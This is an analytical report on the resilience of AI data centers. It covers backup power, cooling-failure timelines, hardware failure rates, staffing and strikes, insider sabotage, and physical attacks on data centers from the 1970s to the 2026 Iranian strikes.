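Serious battery fires remain rare, but reports of data center fires and power failures have increased. The Energy Incident Register, a public database, listed 8 for 2024, 20 for 2025 and 19 for 2026 up to mid-October, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло*, a Russian trade report. The register listed 93 incidents since 2010. Of these, 22 involved UPS or battery rooms and 15 standby generators, while 53 reports did not identify the equipment at fault. Unless those categories overlap, backup equipment was involved in 37 of the 40 incidents with an identified source.

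The register has since grown to 174 incidents, and most of the added incidents happened before 2024. It now lists about 9 incidents a year from 2010 to 2023 and 18 a year since then, so the increase remains after the additions. Better reporting and the number of new data centers could explain much of it. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk also find a gradual rise in major fires and name lithium-ion UPS batteries as a clear contributing factor, with the same caveat about new construction.

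The average data center has become more reliable. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 47% of operators reported an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Of those affected, 56% named power as the main cause of their latest such outage, up from 45% a year earlier, although only 85 operators answered that question. Uptime never counts a grid failure as the cause, because it assumes that a resilient data center has its own power, so its surveys are of little use for judging sites built without generators. According to ServerNews' *Uptime Institute*, 55% of publicly reported outages end within 12 hours, but the share lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years in a row.

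### Running without deliveries

An operator can make a tank of diesel last longer by switching off accelerators. Fuel for 12 hours at full load lasts about a day at half load and five days at a tenth, but the total amount of computing is the same in each case.

| Power supply | Running time with no deliveries | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | none after a cut | the cut itself |
| UPS batteries alone | minutes | empty batteries |
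| Diesel generators with the minimum 12 hours of fuel | half a day at full load, about five days at a tenth | empty tanks |
| Gas turbines, engines or fuel cells | weeks to months while the pipeline flows, minutes if it stops | loss of gas, or worn parts |
| Nuclear reactor | up to about two years, with operators on duty | spent fuel |
| Solar panels with batteries | years, at falling output | worn batteries and electronics |

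The ranges for gas and solar are rough estimates, since nobody has run a large AI campus on either without maintenance. Spare machines would let a gas plant lose some units before its output fell, but the damage Malik describes suggests that a plant run hard could lose several in its first months. A gas plant also depends on the people who keep its pipeline running, many of whom work far from the campus. Solar power with batteries would let a campus run longest without deliveries, but developers have planned very little of it at this scale.

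## Cooling failures and how quickly chips overheat

A campus with enough power can still fail if it cannot get rid of its heat. The reference campus produces about a gigawatt of heat, and its equipment warms up whenever the chips produce heat faster than the cooling system removes it.

### Where the heat goes

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant carries heat from the metal plate on each chip, called a cold plate, to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). There a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate water loop that serves the whole building. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, or a cooling tower, which evaporates some of the water, then releases the loop's heat into the outside air. Some sites near a river or the sea release it there instead. These stages work in series, so if one stops and no spare takes over, the heat stops leaving.

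*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), a paper on simulating such sites, estimates how hot a chip gets with a simple relation:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + P × R

P is the heat the chip gives off, and R is its thermal resistance, the number of degrees each watt raises the chip above the coolant temperature. According to *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), the coolant typically leaves the CDU at 27 °C. Assuming a resistance of 0.04 °C per watt, a 1-kilowatt chip runs 40 °C hotter than the coolant, at 67 °C. If the coolant warms by 20 °C, so does the chip, to 87 °C, which is close to the temperature at which many GPUs start to slow down.

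### How much time the operator has

Once heat stops leaving, the temperature rises at the rate

dT/dt = P / (m × c),

where P is now the heat from the whole rack, m is the mass that absorbs it, and c is the specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. Take a rack that draws 130 kilowatts and has 100 kilograms of water in its loop. The specific heat of water is about 4,186 joules, so the loop warms by 130,000 / (100 × 4,186) = 0.31 °C per second, and a rise of 20 °C takes 64 seconds. The metal in the rack also absorbs heat. If half a tonne of it, with a specific heat of 500 joules, warmed as fast as the water, the same rise would take a little over 100 seconds.

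Published figures are similar. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the formula to a 25-kilogram module that gives off 5 kilowatts, which warms by 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. It concludes that the hardware must cut its own power within a few seconds at most, because moving the work to another machine takes too long. In the experiments reported in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, a cooling failure could shut servers down in less than a minute. Those servers ran on ordinary processors, which usually give off less heat than AI accelerators. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, has called for research on how quickly liquid cooling fails with chips of up to 1,000 watts, which suggests that few people had measured it.

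A chip heats up even faster if the pumps stop, because the heat collects in the cold plate instead of spreading through the loop. Vertiv, which sells power and cooling equipment, claims that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second. This seems pessimistic, because a 1-kilowatt chip attached to a kilogram of copper warms by about 2.6 °C per second, so it would have to start within three degrees of its limit. If it started 20 °C below the limit, it would last about eight seconds, which is still too short for anyone to step in.

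Air-cooled halls overheat much more slowly because their racks give off about a tenth as much heat, which spreads through the room, the equipment and the building. In July 2026, a data hall in the Netherlands that held ordinary servers and storage for Google lost its cooling and took two hours to reach 44 °C, according to Google Cloud (2026). If it started at about 24 °C, it warmed less than a hundredth as fast as the example rack. The first storage clusters shut down after 68 minutes, so some equipment had less time than the average temperature suggests.

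Liquid-cooled racks overheat so quickly that operators rely on backup equipment that takes over automatically. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) reports that spare pumps, sensors or complete units take over in most failures other than leaks. According to the engineering firm Cundall, the pumps can run on UPS batteries after a grid failure while the chillers restart on generators. Until the chillers are running again, only the cold water already in the pipes and tanks can absorb the heat. The reference campus would need about 7,000 tonnes of water, nearly three Olympic swimming pools, to absorb five minutes of heat with a 10 °C rise in water temperature.

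### Throttling, shutdown and damage

To protect itself, an overheating chip first throttles, meaning it runs more slowly and gives off less heat. In the example above, a chip that halves its power runs 20 °C above the coolant instead of 40 °C, and the coolant loop warms half as fast. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip or its server switches off.

An entire training run slows if one GPU throttles and stops if one switches off. Systems that serve user requests can adapt better if the cooling weakens gradually. *ETCInfer* (2026), a system for scheduling AI requests, estimates the time until each GPU throttles, which could let the software send new requests to cooler machines before then.

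A chip that has switched off stops producing heat, so it usually survives. The operator then has to repair the cooling and restart the machines, but not replace the accelerators. A cooling failure therefore usually causes an interruption, sometimes an outage, and seldom a loss of hardware.

Heat damages hardware when poorly protected parts stay hot for a long time. Vertiv identifies memory, power regulators and storage as such parts. Operators increase this risk if they keep machines running in a hot hall, hoping for a quick repair. Leaks can also damage hardware because coolant flows within centimeters of the electronics. An executive at the data center company NTT told Data Center Dynamics that liquid cooling has "more failure scenarios" than air, since it adds pipes, joints and valves that can leak. A leak would probably damage a few racks rather than a whole building.

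### London, July 2022

On July 19, 2022, the hottest day the United Kingdom had ever recorded, several redundant cooling systems failed at once in a Google data center in London. According to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), the company first reduced the heat by shutting down 42% of the region's low-priority virtual machines, the simulated computers that its customers rent. Three and a half hours after the first alert, engineers switched off the building's servers to prevent damage. They needed another four hours to repair the cooling and 14 more to restore the cloud services. The last few virtual machines returned 35 hours after the shutdown.

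Google has three zones in its London region so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one building. But its staff mistakenly routed internal traffic away from all three, and some customers could not reach any copy until the staff fixed the error six hours later.

Two cooling units at Oracle's London data center failed in the same heat when they had to run above their design limits, as ITPro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues* reports, and Oracle powered down some equipment to prevent worse failures. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, lost both of its data centers. Recovery took six weeks, according to Data Center Dynamics, and the failure cost £1.4 million. An official review found that management could probably have prevented it. openDemocracy reports that workers could not find a tap to hose down an overheating cooling unit. The hospital's recovery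 was much slower than Google's, so the length of an outage may depend more on the operator's preparation than on the heat.

### Sydney, August 2023

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from Microsoft's data centers in Sydney. The resulting dip in voltage stopped the chillers for several buildings, and 13 of the chillers did not restart automatically. According to Data Center Dynamics, staff went up to the roofs to restart them by hand. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the loop was so hot that a safety mechanism kept those chillers from starting.

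These five chillers served two data halls whose servers kept heating the water, so the cooling could not recover until the servers stopped. Nearly three hours after the dip, staff began shutting down the remaining servers in both halls. The water cooled, and the chillers were running again 38 minutes later. Most services were back 14 hours after the dip, but Microsoft did not finish the recovery until September 3.

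Heat had damaged some of the storage hardware. Technicians removed components one by one to find the faulty ones and replaced several, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. In its first review, Microsoft said the night team of three was too small to restart the chillers in time on such a large campus, and it temporarily raised the team to seven. Microsoft later corrected this, saying that the three were only the people who could reset chillers and that other staff were also on site. It thought three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the most heavily loaded halls.

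### Aurora, November 2025

Trading on the CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, stopped for more than ten hours starting on the evening of November 27, 2025, because of a cooling failure at the CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, where the exchange runs. The building never lost power. CyrusOne told Bloomberg that the cooling system became overloaded after staff and contractors did not follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). Temperatures inside passed 38 °C even though the night was frigid, according to Fortune (2025).

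The CME said that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. CyrusOne had told its clients about problems at 4:19 that morning, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). The CME had a backup site ready in the New York area but decided against moving there because the information it had suggested the outage would be short.

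### Why spare cooling fails too

All the large operators had spare cooling equipment, but Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* explains that extra chillers offer little protection if they share controls, pipes, power feeds or operating procedures. The Dutch failure of 2026 began with a voltage drop that lasted only 3 milliseconds. The chillers still had power, but the drop knocked out their controller, and the pumps that move their water stopped and did not restart. The backup cooling was out of service because of construction work. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps to manual.

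Amazon had a similar failure in Northern Virginia on May 7, 2026, when several cooling units in one data hall stopped together and the racks shut down. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost three of the five machines that ran its trading system, and the remaining two could not form the required majority. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that engineers had to change code and rebuild the group of machines by hand. Quartz (2026) reports that trading stopped for close to seven hours.

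Three of the failures have detailed timelines, which count here in hours from the moment when the cooling began to fail.

| Failure | Staff shut the servers down | Cooling works again | Most or all services are back |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2022 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Sydney, 2023 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Netherlands, 2026 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 15 |

In each case the operator needed 10 to 14 hours to restore services after the cooling returned, longer than the cooling failure itself. A similar failure across a whole campus would lose less than one campus-day. A campus that runs a single training job might restart sooner than a cloud region with dozens of interdependent services.

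Cooling problems accounted for 14% of outages with an impact in the Uptime Institute's 2026 analysis, second to power problems, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Extreme weather prompts revision of cooling strategies*.

### Water

Cooling towers use up water. Evaporating one kilogram absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so if the reference campus got rid of a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone, it would use about 36 million liters a day, as much as 240,000 people using 150 liters each. A one-day reserve would fill 14 Olympic swimming pools, so few sites are likely to keep more than a short reserve. Once that ran out, the operator would have to cut the computing load to what the rest of the cooling system could handle.

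Owners can avoid depending on a water utility for cooling by using dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, or chillers that release their heat into the air without evaporating water. Both usually need more electricity than a cooling tower, and both lose capacity in hot weather.

More than half of the world's data center capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress, according to *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026). The climate-risk firm First Street put 79% of capacity at high risk from climate hazards, but it also counted wildfires and floods, according to *Heatwaves Add New Risks to India's AI Data Centre Expansion; Here's How* (Outlook Business, 2026). Neither figure is an estimate of how many sites would stop running if they lost their water supply. Google, Microsoft and CyrusOne did not list a lack of water among the causes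 of their failures.

### Flaws in the controllers

Small networked computers control the pumps, chillers and batteries, and outsiders might be able to interfere with them. In June 2026 the press reported that Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, had found serious flaws in network cards for UPS units made by Vertiv and in climate controllers made by Trane. According to SC Media's *New research reveals physical system vulnerabilities in data centers*, an attacker could use the card flaws to disable the connected servers during a blackout or power fluctuation, and the controller flaws to take over the climate system remotely and cause shutdowns or overheating.

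*A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption*, TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), says such flaws "could collapse an entire data center operation". They might well stop a site for hours. Lasting damage seems less likely, because chips have their own thermal protection that does not depend on the building's controller, and staff can run some equipment by hand, as they did in the Netherlands. The bigger concern is that many data centers use the same products, so an attacker able to exploit a flaw could interrupt sites in several countries on the same day, whereas a heatwave or lightning strike affects one area.

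A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that data center operators remain responsible for cooling and its controls regardless of their leases with tenants, and recommends separating these systems from the ordinary computer network.

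## Staff, strikes and sabotage from inside

A few hundred people keep a finished AI campus running. Much of their work can be put off for weeks, but a few tasks must be done within an hour.

### Who does the work

- Technicians replace failed servers, drives and cables. A dead server costs the site a little capacity, so a missed repair can usually wait for weeks.
- Electricians look after the substation, the UPS batteries and the generators. Routine checks can wait for months. If the switch to generators fails, though, the halls stay dark until somebody fixes it.
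- Cooling engineers maintain pumps, chillers and coolant. They have the least time, as the Sydney failure of 2023 showed.
- Remote operators watch the machines from elsewhere, restart servers and update software. One team may cover many sites.
- Guards control who comes in, around the clock.
- Suppliers send parts, fuel and specialists. IBM found that many of the hardware faults in its AI clusters needed a repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

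Companies rarely publish how many people this takes, and most available figures are promises to local governments. Meta promised at least 500 permanent jobs at a Louisiana campus that it plans to expand beyond 2 gigawatts, or about one job for every 4 megawatts. At that ratio, the reference campus would employ 250 people. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends, leave and training, so no more than about 50 would be on site at once if all of them worked in shifts. Older and smaller data centers need far more people per megawatt. Mission Critical reported a forecast that put worldwide data center employment at about 2 million in 2019 and nearly 2.3 million in 2025.

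Replacements are hard to find. In the 2026 global survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. Operators most often lacked electricians and junior operations staff (38% each). In the same survey, 71% would trust a trained AI system to analyze sensor data and alarms, but only 16% would let one do the riskier work of changing the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment.

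### How often the hardware breaks

When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the stops. Software handled nearly all of the stops. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, according to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous compilation of reliability research.

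With eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues found a rate of 2.3 in Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs. The hardest faults for their software were those that corrupt a calculation without stopping it. The team traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and an investigation could take from several hours to several days. That work needs engineers who understand the training software, but they can work remotely.

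Companies count failures so differently that their totals are hard to compare. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recorded 38,236 failures with a clear error signal in three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). This is about four per GPU, or about 90 times the rate of the Llama 3 run. ByteDance still kept its training productive 97% of the time, so most of these failures must have been small faults that software cleared within moments.

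Operators can also handle many faults with nobody on site. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) classifies the repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software accounted for 46% of the tickets, hardware for 41% and the building or its environment for 13%. Remote operators can handle most software faults if the network connection works and they are monitoring the cluster.

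Faults can go unattended even with staff on hand. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. But one memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset, and another fault took a server out of service for 23 hours before a reboot cleared it.

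### A year without repairs

Suppose everybody leaves a campus while power, cooling and the network keep working. Chips then fail one by one and nobody replaces them. If a fraction f of the chips fails permanently in a year, and one dead chip disables its whole group of k chips, the share of groups still working after a year is

(1 − f)^k.

No operator seems to publish f. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates it indirectly at 2.5% to 6%, with a central value of 4%. The 6% figure comes from the Llama 3 run and assumes that a chip died in each of the 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs. Also counting the 72 interruptions caused by GPU memory raises f to 9%.

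The group size k depends on the hardware and software. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, each tray holds four, and software can often work around a failed tray.

| Chips that fail in a year | Working after a year, groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 90% | 82% | 16% |
| 4% | 85% | 72% | 5% |
| 6% | 78% | 61% | 1% |
| 9% | 69% | 47% | 0.1% |

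The last column describes a site where one dead chip disables an entire rack, which is much too pessimistic for software designed to cope with failures. An owner who expected to run a site without repairs would make the groups of chips that fail together as small as possible.

The 9% row probably overstates the number of dead chips, since a restart often clears a GPU fault and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. But the table leaves out every other part that can disable a server. In Meta's later job, GPU memory and GPU processors caused less than a third of the interruptions, while drives, internal connections and network equipment caused many of the others. IBM's reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, cited in *ReviveMoE*, provide a rough check. If these are shares of servers and nobody repairs any, 54% to 78% of the servers still work after a year, about the same range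 as the middle rows for groups of eight.

The loss is small over a strike or an evacuation, compared with a year. At the central rate with eight-chip servers, a campus loses 2.6% of its servers in 30 days. Because the decline is gradual, the output lost over those 30 days equals only 0.4 days of the full campus's output.

A staff absence would affect a large training run sooner, because the run depends on spare servers. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs needs 480 spare servers, under 0.4% of its total, if staff return each failed server within a day. The reference campus would need about 276 at the same proportion. With 4% of its 575,000 chips failing each year, the campus loses about 63 chips a day, so this reserve would last a little over four days without repairs. The run would then have to continue on fewer servers, which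 the method of Salpekar and colleagues is meant to allow. Cui and colleagues recommend a reserve of 5–20%, and 5% would last about eight weeks.

Shared equipment threatens an unattended site more than dead chips do. GPU errors caused none of Delta's eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Three came from the network, two from file storage, one from power fluctuations during a tornado and two from maintenance. Excluding maintenance, that is about one outage every 142 days. If such outages occur at random and the first one stops the site until people return, a campus has a 19% chance of stopping within 30 days and about an 8% chance of lasting a year. The expected loss over a 30-day absence is about 3 campus-days, seven times the loss from dead chips.

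Delta is a university machine far smaller than a gigawatt campus, so this is only a rough guide. Operators could probably have cleared some of its outages remotely. A commercial campus has more duplicate equipment but also many more components that can fail. An abandoned campus would most likely run near full capacity for weeks or months, then stop suddenly at a time nobody could choose in advance.

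### Servers that nobody could reach

In an experiment called Project Natick, Microsoft kept 855 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. Nobody could repair them. Microsoft found that they failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

Reports differ on how many servers failed. TechRadar reported that eight of the 855 servers at sea failed in two years. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* gives six failures at sea and eight among the 135 servers on land. The comment is the weaker source, but its numbers fit Microsoft's ratio better, since the failure rate at sea would be 0.7%, about an eighth of the 5.9% on land. TechRadar may have reported the land count as the sea count.

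Microsoft's team suspected two causes, according to Fortune (2020). The capsule contained dry nitrogen, which, unlike oxygen, does not corrode metal, and there were no people inside to knock into equipment. The capsule differed from the land site in both ways, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Human error does cause failures on land, as in Daejeon and Aurora.

If sealing an AI data center cut its chip failures by the same factor, from 4% to 0.5% a year, 96% of its eight-chip servers would still work after a year. This estimate is optimistic because Natick's machines were ordinary cloud servers, whose parts never had to withstand the heat and power swings of AI training. Microsoft has also shelved the project. Still, the project's leader, Ben Cutler, said Natick lost servers at a considerably lower rate than the one at which, in his economic model, an undersea site would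 cost the same as a land site. An owner can therefore leave dead machines where they are, if the site is designed for it from the start.

Sealing the servers away protects them from clumsy repairs but does nothing for the power and cooling outside the capsule.

### Strikes

In the 1980s, British civil servants showed that a small number of computer staff could disrupt a government's work. During a 1981 pay dispute, their unions called selective strikes at the computer centers that processed taxes, and members who stayed at work helped pay the strikers. The strikes delayed tax revenue for months. In 1984, computer staff at the social security center in Newcastle went on strike for months over shift pay.

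Those strikes worked quickly because operators had to load tapes and start jobs by hand on every shift. Software now does that work in an AI data center, so a walkout would take effect slowly. At the loss rates above, the reference campus would lose about 3 campus-days in the first month of a strike by its entire staff, even if the owner found no replacements.

No strike seems to have stopped an AI data center. The trade unions with the most members in the industry mainly represent the workers who build data centers, so they have good reason to want more of them. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reports that data centers make up nearly half the current work of an electricians' union local near Washington, D.C. The local's political coordinator speaks at council meetings in favor of new projects, and one apprentice was working 60 hours a week at overtime rates. *Why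 unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes a labor movement divided between wanting the construction jobs and fearing that AI will replace other workers.

The long hours cause resentment too. Electricians at an Amazon site on the edge of Silicon Valley worked 58-hour weeks, and a union steward there told Labor Notes that he could not wait to leave (*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise*, 2026). A strike by these electricians would delay new capacity but would not affect sites already running.

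American law gives most private-sector workers a right to strike, but union contracts usually ban strikes while in force. Employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but not those who strike over the employer's illegal conduct. The president can ask a court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. In Britain, unions must give at least ten days' notice of a strike, and employment agencies may not supply temporary workers to do the strikers' jobs.

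A union that walks out suddenly during a cooling failure could lose its legal protection. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the US Supreme Court let a concrete company sue a union whose drivers had stopped work with loaded trucks, because the union had not taken reasonable precautions against foreseeable damage. A union at a data center would probably have to leave the power and cooling in a safe state before striking, which would give the owner time to bring in other people.

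Managers can step in on the same day if they know the equipment. When contract talks at the New York utility Con Edison broke down in July 2012, the company locked out more than 8,000 workers, and about 5,000 managers kept the electricity on for nearly four weeks. A cloud company with dozens of sites could fly in technicians from its other locations. Outside contractors would take longer, since more than half of operators already struggle to fill vacancies, and specialists such as high-voltage electricians may need weeks to learn an unfamiliar site. Owners with only one or two campuses are more exposed, as are those whose staff strike at every site at once.

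Chip factories are similarly automated. After thousands of workers at Samsung, one of the largest makers of memory chips, went on strike in South Korea in July 2024, the company said production had continued without disruption. Even if a strike stopped a chip factory, existing AI data centers would keep running, though the supply of new accelerators and spare parts would slow.

### Letters from researchers

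Researchers and software engineers have a different kind of leverage because they can slow down the next model by leaving, and companies worry about losing them to competitors.

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, with a largely new board.

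In the letter, employees threatened to resign, but nobody stopped work. The threat succeeded because almost everyone signed and could work elsewhere. The employees wanted OpenAI to carry on under Altman, so the episode is weak evidence that staff could make a company halt its AI systems. If researchers left a company over safety, the models it had already trained would keep serving users, and a competitor might hire the researchers to build the next ones.

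In July 2026 another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", circulated among AI researchers, again without a strike. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, reports that Google DeepMind staff in the United Kingdom voted in May to unionize in opposition to military uses of the company's AI. More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a program that records their computer use to train AI models.

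Meta also dismissed around 10% of its workforce that month. Technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 people since 2025, according to Bansal, and ordinary software staff who fear for their jobs have less bargaining power than the OpenAI researchers did. Electricians and cooling engineers have more because data centers cannot easily replace them, but there is no evidence that many of them want the sites to close.

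### Sabotage by insiders

Employees can also sabotage a site. An insider already has access and knows which equipment matters, so one person can do as much damage in a moment as a strike might do in months.

A few documented cases indicate how long the damage lasts:

- In August 2014, somebody sabotaged the turbine of the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium. The reactor was out of service until December. Investigators suspected an insider, but no court has convicted anyone.
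- In 2018, a former Cisco engineer deleted 456 virtual machines that ran the company's Webex Teams service, five months after he had resigned. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working, some for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on the repair and refunded customers more than $1 million. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.
- In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said that the damage was confined to a research project and that its commercial models were unaffected. It also denied reports that the incident had involved 8,000 GPUs.

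At Doel the repair took months because the saboteur had damaged large machinery. Cisco lost no hardware and rebuilt its service from software. An insider who deleted files at an AI campus would cause an outage at worst, unless the files included the only copy of a checkpoint. If an insider did lasting damage to the power or cooling equipment, the campus would have to wait for repairs or spare parts, as with any other breakdown.

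The ByteDance case has no equivalent in ordinary data centers. Tampering with a training run may go unnoticed because a model that trains badly can look like a failed experiment. Meta's engineers took up to several days to trace accidental faults that corrupted calculations, and a deliberate fault could take longer if the person responsible tried to disguise it. The sabotage would waste computing time while every accelerator kept working normally.

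Employers check criminal records and work history before hiring and limit each person's access to what the job requires. They can also require a second person to approve any command that could delete a system, and cancel employees' access on the day they leave. That last step would probably have prevented the Cisco case. None of these measures stops a trusted employee who later turns against the employer. Federal rules for American nuclear power plants go further, requiring a psychological assessment and ongoing behavioral observation for anyone with unescorted access to the most sensitive areas. Private data centers appear to face no comparable federal requirement, although government customers often require background checks in their contracts.

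The damage one insider could do depends on their job. A technician or guard works at one campus, where duplicate equipment limits how much one person could disable before colleagues noticed. Remote operators sometimes have access to all of a company's sites, so a saboteur among them could cause interruptions in several countries at once, which no local walkout could do. The company could usually restore its software from backups within days.

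## Attacks on the buildings, from the 1970s to 2026

Small political groups attacked computer centers long before anyone used them for AI, and did little lasting harm. In 2026 Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers from the air. Some services were back within hours, but some sites lost their customers' data or closed for good.

### Small groups

In 1970, students protesting the Vietnam War occupied the computer center at New York University and demanded $100,000 for the safe return of its largest machine. Some of them tried to burn it as they left, but members of the mathematics faculty stopped the fire in time. Later that decade, Italian far-left groups, including the Red Brigades, attacked computer offices because they saw computers as tools of state control. In France, a group called CLODO, a committee for "liquidating or diverting" computers, set fire to offices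 around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983, including one belonging to the electronics company Philips. Its members claimed to work with computers. The police never identified them, and the group went quiet after 1983.

These attacks destroyed machines and records, but companies and ministries kept buying computers. Each fire damaged only one office, and an owner with copies of its tapes elsewhere could rent or buy a new machine. A small group trying to avoid arrest also has trouble attacking the same place twice, and some of the worst losses in 2026 followed repeat attacks.

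In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, after he tried to get explosives from an undercover agent. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Amazon has many data centers in Northern Virginia, so he would have come nowhere near knocking out about 70% of the internet, as he had hoped. In May 2026, a cooling failure in a single Amazon hall there stopped trading on Coinbase for hours. Destroying a building would have affected more customers for longer, but most of Amazon's region would have kept running.

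Opposition to new AI data centers has sometimes turned violent too. The arsonists who blacked out part of Berlin in January 2026 named AI among their motives, though they burned power cables, not computers. Someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Such threats might frighten other officials into refusing permits, but they don't affect sites already running.

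### The Gulf and Iran, March to September 2026

In February 2022 a Russian missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's backup data center in Kyiv, according to *«Скорбная Data»*, RTVI's Russian-language account of the later strikes. Ukraine's parliament had voted a week earlier to let public bodies keep data in commercial clouds, and agencies moved much of it abroad. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, describes physical attacks on data centers as unique to 2026, which overlooks the Kyiv strike. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense institute RUSI, makes the narrower claim, which seems right, that Iran was the first to use physical force against the public cloud, meaning data centers where anyone can rent capacity.

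Iran attacked data centers in early March 2026, when it retaliated against American and Israeli attacks by striking Gulf states that host American bases. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) within a week. Another drone came down close to an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said at the time that the strikes had caused structural damage, disrupted the power supply and, in some places, led to further damage from the water used against fires (quoted in Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Several banking, payment, taxi and delivery services in the UAE failed for a while, according to Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus*.

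Amazon's cloud regions, like Google's, have several zones, and ordinary fires and equipment faults usually affect only one. The Iranian strikes affected all three zones in the UAE and, by April, two in Bahrain.

After the first Bahrain zone failed, Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. Most did so before the second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Customers therefore saved much of their data in the weeks between the two failures. Amazon wrote in an undated notice, *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*, that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

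It is unclear when the Bahrain site was first attacked. Goldman gives April 30, but Amazon had reported damage there in March. Both dates could be right if Goldman is not counting the drone that came down nearby.

On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) found no comment from Amazon and no independent confirmation. Goldman reports that satellite images showed extensive damage to the site but does not separate the effects of the different attacks. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the July strike could have interrupted very little service, but it may have ended any repairs.

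On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. A zone can contain several data centers, and the damage in Bahrain extended over more than one zone, so Amazon's statement covers more than the data hosted only at two facilities that Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations described. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone). It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones and replace equipment, and it promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

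Amazon does not publish the size of these sites, so the computing capacity it lost is unknown.

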